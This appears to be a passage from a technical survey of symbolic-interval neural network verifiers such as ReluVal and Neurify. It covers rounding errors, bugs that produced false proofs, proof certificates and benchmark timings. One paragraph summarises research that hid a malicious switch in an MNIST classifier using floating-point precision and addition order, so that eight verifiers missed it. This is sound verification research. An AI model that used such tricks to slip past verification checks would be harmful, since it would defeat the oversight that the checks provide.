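Adding this amount to an upper expression, or subtracting it from a lower one, makes the bound valid again. In the example the amount is (1/3 − 0.33) · 3 = 0.01, and 0.33x + 0.01 is at least x/3 everywhere on the box. If an input is never negative, as with pixel brightness, the program can instead round that input's coefficient up in the upper expression and down in the lower one.

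The program must also round Neurify's slope u/(u − l) up for the upper line, because a smaller slope would put the line below the ReLU at u. The lower line is less sensitive to rounding, since any slope between 0 and 1 is sound.

The ReluVal paper says that the program rounds every new interval and symbolic interval outward, but does not explain how it treats coefficients. The Neurify paper claims outward rounding after every floating-point computation, but Henriksen and Lomuscio, who worked with Neurify's source code, report that this rounding is optional and applies only when the program computes numeric bounds from an expression. The matrix multiplications that produce the coefficients use OpenBLAS, a fast library that does not usually support outward rounding.

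VeriNet has the same option and the same gap. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correctness, but they expect most of the other errors to average out, since ordinary rounding goes up about as often as down. This makes large errors unlikely but still possible.

They also argue that full outward rounding would make the bounds too loose. A 512 × 512 layer on a 784-pixel image takes about 200 million multiplications, and an error of 10⁻⁸ in each adds up to around 2. This total covers all 512 neurons, so it overstates the error for a single neuron, whose expression involves only about 401,000 of the multiplications. Those give an error of about 0.004 for inputs no larger than 1, though additions contribute further errors and later layers can magnify them.

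A program could keep the fast library and add a safety margin afterwards. Leaving aside numbers too large or too small for the format, the rounding error in a 32-bit sum of n products wⱼaⱼ is at most about

n · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ |wⱼaⱼ|

whatever the order of addition. Computing these margins takes a second matrix multiplication, with all minus signs removed, and so roughly doubles the work.

### Errors in the programs

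Rounding has caused wrong answers in practice. Wang and colleagues left two ACAS Xu networks out of their comparison for property φ₂ because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for them. A user can expose a false counterexample fairly easily by running the network on it, but a false proof comes with no comparable input to test.

Brix and Noll found false proofs when they compared Neurify with Debona. They ran Neurify on 1,000 images for each of seven networks. In two of the 7,000 analyses, it reported that no adversarial example existed although one provably did. Their table lists 1,957 images that Neurify reported as safe, so about one in a thousand of these results was wrong. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because a false proof is detected only if somebody finds the counterexample.

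Brix and Noll attribute the two false proofs to bugs in the program. They used 64-bit numbers throughout, so greater precision did not prevent the false proofs. They also report that Neurify's results varied between runs, because some bugs can make the outcome depend on which thread finishes first. Other bugs, they report, made the program miss parts of the search space. Outward rounding cannot correct errors of this kind, since even a correctly rounded bound does not cover cases the program never examined.

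Henriksen and Lomuscio changed two things in Neurify's source code that affected their results. The first was the constraints for a split ReLU. Neurify split on the sign of the neuron's stored expression without allowing for errors from earlier unstable ReLUs. This was correct on fully connected networks, because the released program started splitting in the first layers, where the expressions are exact. On the convolutional network, it skipped the convolutional layers and started with the first fully connected layer, whose expressions already contained errors. This put some inputs in the wrong case, and the program could miss a counterexample among them.

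If q is the stored expression and the neuron's input can exceed it by up to e₊ or fall short of it by up to e₋, the corrected constraints are

on: q + e₊ ≥ 0

off: q − e₋ ≤ 0

The two cases now overlap, but together they include every input on the correct side. The other change concerned the timer. Neurify reset it after the first symbolic pass, so its reported times excluded that pass.

On one image Neurify reported "underflow", meaning that it had split every available ReLU without deciding whether the property held. VeriNet found a counterexample for the same image. Henriksen and Lomuscio suspect that limited precision caused the underflow and suggest that 64-bit numbers might have helped. An underflow result leaves the property undecided but does not certify a false property as true.

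### Real numbers and the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a statement about an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers and rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one.

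In the one-input example, the ideal output at x = 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is x − (x + 1) = −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 1 rounds back to x, so the deployed network outputs 0. Symbolic intervals cancel the two x terms and give exactly −1, as would a verifier with unlimited precision. Plain interval arithmetic with outward rounding bounds x + 1 by [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the output by [−2, 0], which contains both −1 and 0. Symbolic intervals are tighter because they cancel terms, but that cancellation is not always valid in the deployed network's rounded arithmetic.

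The order of addition also affects the rounded result. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the software and the number of images they process together. Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals always contain the real-number result but may miss the floating-point result of a network that adds in another order.

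Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide malicious behaviour in an MNIST classifier. An added neuron computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the result switches the behaviour on or off. Switching it on reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. In other versions, the switch depended on the order of addition. They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and all of them missed the precision-based version and the hardest order-based one. The latter never activated in the eight environments they tried, although some orders of addition would trigger it.

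The argument applies to both ReluVal and Neurify, even with perfect outward rounding, although neither was tested. However, these networks were built to deceive a verifier, and the results do not show that ordinary networks often behave differently from their ideal versions. In the one-input example, rounding changes the output by only about 10⁻⁷ for x in [−1, 3], so a property that holds with a clear margin would still hold.

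Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They suggest that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about where the network runs, such as a fixed order of addition that it can follow. A verifier could instead widen each neuron's bounds by the margin for rounded sums, calculated for the deployed network's arithmetic. This covers every order of ordinary addition at a given precision, but the wider bounds may leave more properties undecided.

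### Proofs that another program can check

In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* ("PWL" stands for piecewise linear), Gokavarapu (2025) proposes that verifiers attach a certificate to each step of a proof, so that users who do not trust the verifier have evidence. The solver may find the certificates with floating-point arithmetic, but a separate program checks them with exact fractions.

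For a case without counterexamples, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Write the case's constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables. If no v satisfies them all, there are numbers y ≥ 0 with

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0

This result is called Farkas' lemma. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction that 0 is at most a negative number.

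The proof that f(x) ≥ −1.5 for the one-input example included the case x ≤ 0, in which the output is −(x + 1). A counterexample would have to satisfy

x ≤ 0

−x ≤ −0.5

With both multipliers equal to 1, the inequalities sum to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so they have no solution. Gokavarapu shows that such a certificate never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers for d variables. Neurify's linear programs on MNIST images have only the 784 pixels as variables, so a certificate needs at most 785 nonzero multipliers.

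Certificates can also justify a bound. In the steering network, the output is x + 2y, and adding 1 times x ≤ 6 to 2 times y ≤ 5 gives x + 2y ≤ 16. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the coefficients already in the symbolic interval.

The checker accepts only multipliers that satisfy the equations exactly. A solver's rounded values may be slightly off, in which case the program must correct them first. To confirm a whole proof, the checker must also verify that the constraints describe the network correctly and that the cases together cover the input box. It could then detect a missing case or a wrong split constraint of the kind found in Neurify. The certificates still apply to the network over real numbers, so they do not close the gap that Szász and colleagues describe.

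## What the measurements show

The main timings for ReluVal and Neurify date from 2018 and compare the two programs with Reluplex and with each other. Other researchers have since tested Neurify on the same networks and newer methods on the same problems.

### Times on the aircraft networks

In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues checked 15 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, ten from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. They report using a server with 16 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, although they give 8 cores in the abstract. For Neurify they used an 8-core server with the same amount of memory. The Neurify paper lists the same times for Reluplex and ReluVal as the ReluVal paper, so Wang and colleagues apparently did not rerun either program.

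All times below are in seconds, and ">" means that Reluplex reached a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| φ₂ | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| φ₃ | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| φ₄ | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 54.6 |
| φ₅ | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21.4 |
| φ₆ | 1 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.48 |
| φ₇ | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
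| φ₈ | 1 | 43,200 | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| φ₉ | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| φ₁₀ | 1 | 23,683 | 10.9 | 1.16 |
| φ₁₁ | 1 | 4,395 | 27.9 | 0.62 |
| φ₁₂ | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 0.13 |
| φ₁₃ | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | 38.1 |
| φ₁₄ | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | 22.9 |
| φ₁₅ | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 91.7 |

ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on every property, but the speedup varied widely. It took only 5% less time on φ₂ but was 24,580 times as fast on φ₁₂. On φ₁ it took about four hours, while Reluplex still had no result after five days.

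The ReluVal paper reports an average speed-up of 200 times but doesn't explain how it was calculated. The arithmetic mean of the 15 speed-ups is about 2,300, mostly because of φ₁₂, and the median is 107. ReluVal took about 49 hours in total, and Reluplex took at least 420, which is at least 8.5 times as long. ReluVal spent two thirds of its total time on φ₂.

Some of the speed-up may come from the hardware. ReluVal runs in parallel more easily than Reluplex, and neither paper states how many cores Reluplex used. If Reluplex used one core and ReluVal used 16, ReluVal may have used more processor time than Reluplex on φ₂, φ₃ and φ₉. The speed-ups of hundreds or thousands of times are too large to explain this way.

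Neurify was up to 45 times as fast as ReluVal, with the largest gain on φ₁₁. It was slower only on φ₁₂, where both programs finish in about a tenth of a second. The mean of the 15 speedup factors is about 16, a little below the average of 20 that Wang and colleagues report, and the median is 10. They also report a factor of 5,000 over Reluplex, calling it an average in one place and a maximum in another. The largest factor in their results is 148,872, for φ₆.

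### What each part of ReluVal contributed

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each of ReluVal's main components reduced the number of successive cuts (the depth) and the running time.

| Component | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the input to cut by its influence | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
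| Monotonicity test | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Each extra level of depth can double the number of boxes, so a modest reduction in depth can save a great deal of time. If every branch went 26 cuts deep, there would be about 67 million boxes at the bottom. At 13 cuts, there would be 8,192, or 99.99% fewer. Symbolic intervals therefore account for most of ReluVal's advantage over plain intervals with bisection. But the paper gives only percentages, some of them as "up to" values, without the depths or times behind them.

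The ReluVal paper's introduction also claims that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. The evaluation contains no measurements of this error, and the depths and running times it reports can't be used to work out how loose the bounds were.

### Handwritten digits

The first image results were much weaker than those on ACAS Xu. ReluVal's MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, classified 98.28% of the test images correctly. Out of 1,000 images, ReluVal proved local robustness for 956 at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2, where ε is again the largest change in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. At larger values of ε, the success rate quickly fell towards zero.

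The introduction gives the overall result as 39.4% of 5,000 images, for changes of up to 5. The 5,000 are probably the same 1,000 images counted at five values of ε. If so, ReluVal produced 1,970 proofs, 1,677 of them for the two smallest values and only 293 for the 3,000 cases at ε = 3, 4 and 5.

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on three fully connected MNIST networks, with 100 images per value of ε and a one-hour limit per case. The largest had the same shape as ReluVal's network and almost the same accuracy.

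| Hidden layers | Result | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | Proved | 85 | 73 | 71 | 34 | 4 |
| 2 × 24 | Counterexample | 15 | 27 | 29 | 66 | 96 |
| 2 × 50 | Proved | 100 | 89 | 68 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 × 50 | Counterexample | 0 | 11 | 26 | 74 | 83 |
| 2 × 512 | Proved | 96 | 87 | 79 | 33 | 27 |
| 2 × 512 | Counterexample | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 23 |

Neurify settled every case on the smallest network, but on the largest it left 61 of 100 images undecided at ε = 10 and 50 at ε = 15. The number of undecided cases can fall as ε grows because counterexamples become common enough to find easily, so a high rate of settled cases does not always mean the bounds are tight. In a separate test with a 20-minute limit, ReluVal ran out of time on every case with ε of at least 5.

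### How much narrower the output ranges became

To measure the bounds themselves, Wang and colleagues averaged the output widths over 100 images and five values of ε from 1 to 25:

| Hidden layers | Plain intervals | Neurify's sloped bounds | Reported improvement | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 111.87 | 52.22 | 114.23% | 53% |
| 2 × 50 | 230.27 | 101.72 | 126.38% | 56% |
| 2 × 512 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 103.63% | 51% |

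The paper calculates "improvement" by dividing the old width by the new one and subtracting 1, which is why the figure can exceed 100%. The sloped bounds roughly halved the average width, from 111.87 to 52.22, which the paper reports as a 114.23% improvement. Plain intervals get wider as ε grows, so the average gives most weight to the largest boxes, where nearly every method is loose.

The comparison is also with plain interval arithmetic, not with ReluVal. The Neurify paper claims that sloped bounds remove on average 59.64% more of the estimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals, but neither the main text nor the appendix contains the data for this number.

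The reduction in width can understate the reduction in error. In the steering network, symbolic intervals narrow the computed output range from [0, 22] to [6, 16], which reduces the width by 55% but removes all of the error. The halved widths on MNIST could therefore correspond to a larger reduction in error, but calculating it would require the true output ranges, which the paper does not report.

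### Tighter bounds or better splitting

Neurify differs from ReluVal in both its bounds and how it divides a problem. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues gave ReluVal Neurify's sloped bounds but kept its input bisection. They ran this version on the three fully connected MNIST networks, with ten minutes per case and ε from 1 to 10. The sloped bounds alone let ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average. Neurify, which has the same bounds but splits ReLUs, settled up to 65% more, though it is unclear from the text whether that is relative to the original ReluVal or the improved version. Either way, splitting ReLUs seems to have mattered more than the new bounds on these 784-input images.

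A second experiment used a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Here the researchers ran the sloped bounds once with and once without ReLU splitting:

| ε | Undecided without splitting | Undecided with splitting | Proved with splitting | Counterexamples with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
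| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Splitting settled 18.88 more images out of 100 on average, but the type of result varied with ε. At ε = 5 it settled another 46 images, and at most two of these can have been counterexamples. From ε = 10 upwards it settled 85 more cases, of which 84 were counterexamples and one was a proof. Splitting thus extends the range of ε in which Neurify can prove robustness, but beyond that range Neurify is useful mainly for finding counterexamples.

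The number of splits also limits how much extra running time helps. For 37 ACAS Xu cases and 60 MNIST cases that Neurify proved, the running time grew exponentially with the depth of the search. Doubling the time limit may therefore allow only about one more level of splits.

### Malware detectors and a driving network

The three networks with the most inputs came from Drebin, a collection of Android apps. Each network takes 545,334 features of an app as input and classifies the app as malicious or harmless. The property was that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, must not cause it to be classified as harmless.

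The Neurify paper's Drebin results contradict each other. Its overview lists 458 proofs and 21 counterexamples for the first network, while its detailed results list 21 proofs and 458 counterexamples. The detailed results must have the two labels swapped, because they list counterexamples for all 100 apps at the smallest setting, 10, but proofs of safety for 12 of them at the largest, 200. A counterexample at the smaller setting would still exist at the larger one. With the labels corrected, Neurify proved all 100 apps safe at the smallest setting on each of the three networks. At the largest setting, it proved 77 safe on the network with 100 ReLUs but only 11 on the one with 400, where it left 74 undecided.

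For the convolutional MNIST network, the overview mistakenly lists 91 proofs and 476 counterexamples, but the detailed results add up to 476 proofs and 91 counterexamples.

Neurify's largest test was a convolutional network that steers a car from camera images. It has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs, and Wang and colleagues describe Neurify as the first formal tool to check such a network systematically. The property was that the steering direction must stay within 30 degrees of its original value. They used ten images and allowed an hour for each case:

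| Allowed change | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel separately | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel separately | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel separately | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness of the whole image | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness of the whole image | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness of the whole image | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

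When every pixel could change separately, Neurify proved only half of the cases even at the smallest size of change, and none at 5 or above. At 8, it found a counterexample for every image. Brightness changes, which a single number describes, were much easier. For contrast changes, Neurify proved all ten cases at factors of 0.99 and 1.01, but only one at 0.5. So Neurify can handle networks with more than 10,000 ReLUs, but so few images give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds.

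### Finding counterexamples

Both papers also compare the programs with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients from a starting input to look for an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal found a counterexample in all 40 ACAS Xu cases with known violations, while the attack succeeded on 24 with 50 starting points and on 6 with 10. In the Neurify comparison, which used 60 MNIST cases, the attack succeeded on 47% with 20 starting points.

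The comparison favors Neurify because all 60 cases were ones in which Neurify had already found a counterexample. Its success rate therefore had to be 100%, and the test excluded any case that the attack could solve but Neurify could not.

Later work suggests that gradient search and symbolic bounds work best together. VeriNet starts a gradient search from the false counterexamples that its linear-programming solver returns. Henriksen and Lomuscio report that VeriNet found every counterexample in their experiments in less than a second, while comparable programs ran for an hour on several of the same images without reaching an answer.

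### Other researchers' tests of Neurify

On MNIST networks, VeriNet was about ten times as fast as the leading complete verifiers, including Neurify, on safe cases and about a thousand times as fast on unsafe ones. VeriNet computes its bounds in the same way as Neurify's released program, so tighter bounds can hardly explain the difference. The gradient search is the likely reason for the speedup on unsafe cases, while the speedup on safe ones probably comes from VeriNet's choice of which ReLU to split and a more efficient program. VeriNet also verified networks with more than 50,000 ReLUs that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

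Brix and Noll separated the effect of programming from that of tighter bounds more directly. Debona 1.0 is a partial rewrite of Neurify that computes the same initial bounds, and version 1.1 adds the new lower line. They analysed 1,000 images per network on an eight-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, with ε = 5 for the convolutional network and ε = 10 for the others. The times are averages over the images that all three programs settled. Each cell lists the results for Neurify, Debona 1.0 and Debona 1.1, in order.

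| Hidden layers | Average time (seconds) | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 4.3 / 1.1 / 0.9 | 222 / 227 / 227 |
| 2 × 50 | 83.8 / 31.1 / 13.1 | 215 / 250 / 264 |
| 2 × 512 | 6.9 / 3.1 / 0.4 | 12 / 17 / 59 |
| 3 × 24 | 16.5 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 371 / 391 / 391 |
| 3 × 50 | 134.5 / 75.0 / 29.6 | 218 / 268 / 301 |
| 5 × 24 | 91.1 / 75.6 / 42.8 | 246 / 260 / 270 |
| Convolutional | 2.8 / 5.9 / 5.2 | 673 / 674 / 865 |

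Rewriting the code alone reduced the average time on fully connected networks by 17% to 74%, so comparisons between two verifiers can reflect the quality of the code as much as the method. On the convolutional network, the new lower line narrowed the initial output range from 21.5 to 14.6 on average, which was enough to prove another 191 images robust. On the 2 × 512 network, however, Debona 1.1 found fewer counterexamples than Neurify (224 compared with 252), because the new bounds changed the order of the search and it reached some counterexamples too late.

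Four of these networks are the ones from the Neurify paper, so the two sets of results for Neurify should roughly agree. On the 2 × 512 network they do not:

| Hidden layers | ε | Proved, Neurify paper | Proved, Brix and Noll | Counterexample, Neurify paper | Counterexample, Brix and Noll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 10 | 34% | 22.2% | 66% | 77.0% |
| 2 × 50 | 10 | 9% | 21.5% | 74% | 66.3% |
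| 2 × 512 | 10 | 33% | 1.2% | 6% | 25.2% |
| Convolutional | 5 | 86% | 67.3% | 2% | 3.7% |

The choice of images could explain some of these differences, but not a drop from 33% to 1.2%. Both studies allowed one hour per image on eight cores, but Brix and Noll had much less memory, used 64-bit numbers, and may have used a different version of Neurify. Neither paper explains the gap, so the published success rates for this network are best treated as uncertain.

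### Bounds without any splitting

Szász and Bánhelyi compared four ways of computing bounds in a single pass. One method, which they call separated propagation, uses 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU, as ReluVal does, and a sloped line as the upper bound, as Neurify does. Another uses two parallel lines and a new variable for each unstable ReLU, which is close to how Neurify's released program works. For inputs of width 0.02, the average output widths on two ordinarily trained networks were:

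| Network | Plain intervals | Separate bounds | Parallel lines with new variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 500 neurons | 35.15 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 1,088.51 | 123.84 | 1.20 |

Linear expressions in the inputs narrowed the ranges by a factor of about 9 to 12. Tracking the errors at hidden neurons narrowed them by a further factor of 35 on the first network and 103 on the second. It was also faster on an ordinary processor, where one pass through the six-layer network took 0.076 seconds with new variables and 25.21 seconds with separate bounds. On a graphics processor both took about 5 or 6 milliseconds, so the large difference on the ordinary processor probably reflects how the researchers programmed the method.

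The study's printed formula for affine arithmetic may explain why that method gave such wide ranges for larger inputs. In the formula, the coefficient of each new symbol is an interval instead of a number. Two equal intervals do not cancel when subtracted, so the dependency problem would affect the coefficients too.

### Where the technique stands now

In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio still described symbolic interval propagation as the most scalable basis for complete verification of networks with many inputs. There was little evidence at the time comparing tools under the same conditions. Teams in that year's first verification competition used very different hardware, so Brix and Noll considered the results incomparable. They later tested Debona on four of the competition's settings. In three of them, it settled 186 of 238 cases in total, about as many as the top tools. It failed on most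 cases in the fourth, where each pixel could change by 76.5.

For networks with few inputs, forward propagation remained competitive. Kern and colleagues ran nnenum, the highest-scoring program on ACAS Xu in the 2021 competition, and ZoPE, which propagates zonotopes, on the 180 problems with which they had tested the parts of DPNeurifyFV. Each program used a single thread, with these results:

| Program | Solved | Time for solved problems (seconds) |
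|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 175 | 1,048.2 |
| ZoPE | 176 | 205.9 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 52.7 |
| DPNeurifyFV without its rule for choosing which input to cut | 177 | 345.8 |
| DPNeurifyFV testing only midpoints for counterexamples | 178 | 66.3 |

With symbolic intervals but no fresh variables for hidden neurons, DPNeurifyFV solved fewer problems than nnenum and took longer. Restricting nnenum to one thread removed any benefit it gets from parallel processing.

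The problems came from properties φ₁ to φ₄, on which Neurify spent about 17,600 seconds in 2018. The full DPNeurifyFV program solved 178 of the 180 problems in less than a minute in total, on a single thread of a desktop computer. The comparison is only rough, because the machines and the sets of networks differ and DPNeurifyFV's time excludes the two problems it left unsolved.

On larger networks, the leading verifiers have moved to backward substitution. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024, builds on CROWN's backward bounds. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound on the output, whereas Neurify sets them with a fixed formula for each ReLU. It also includes the constraints from split ReLUs in the same calculation, so it can run mostly on a graphics processor without a linear-programming solver. Shiqi Wang, who was first author on the ReluVal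 and Neurify papers, is one of its developers.

Researchers still publish new methods that propagate symbolic intervals forwards. One of them, DCut (2026), uses Neurify's sloped bounds, and Hjort and Rezine still compared it with ReluVal.
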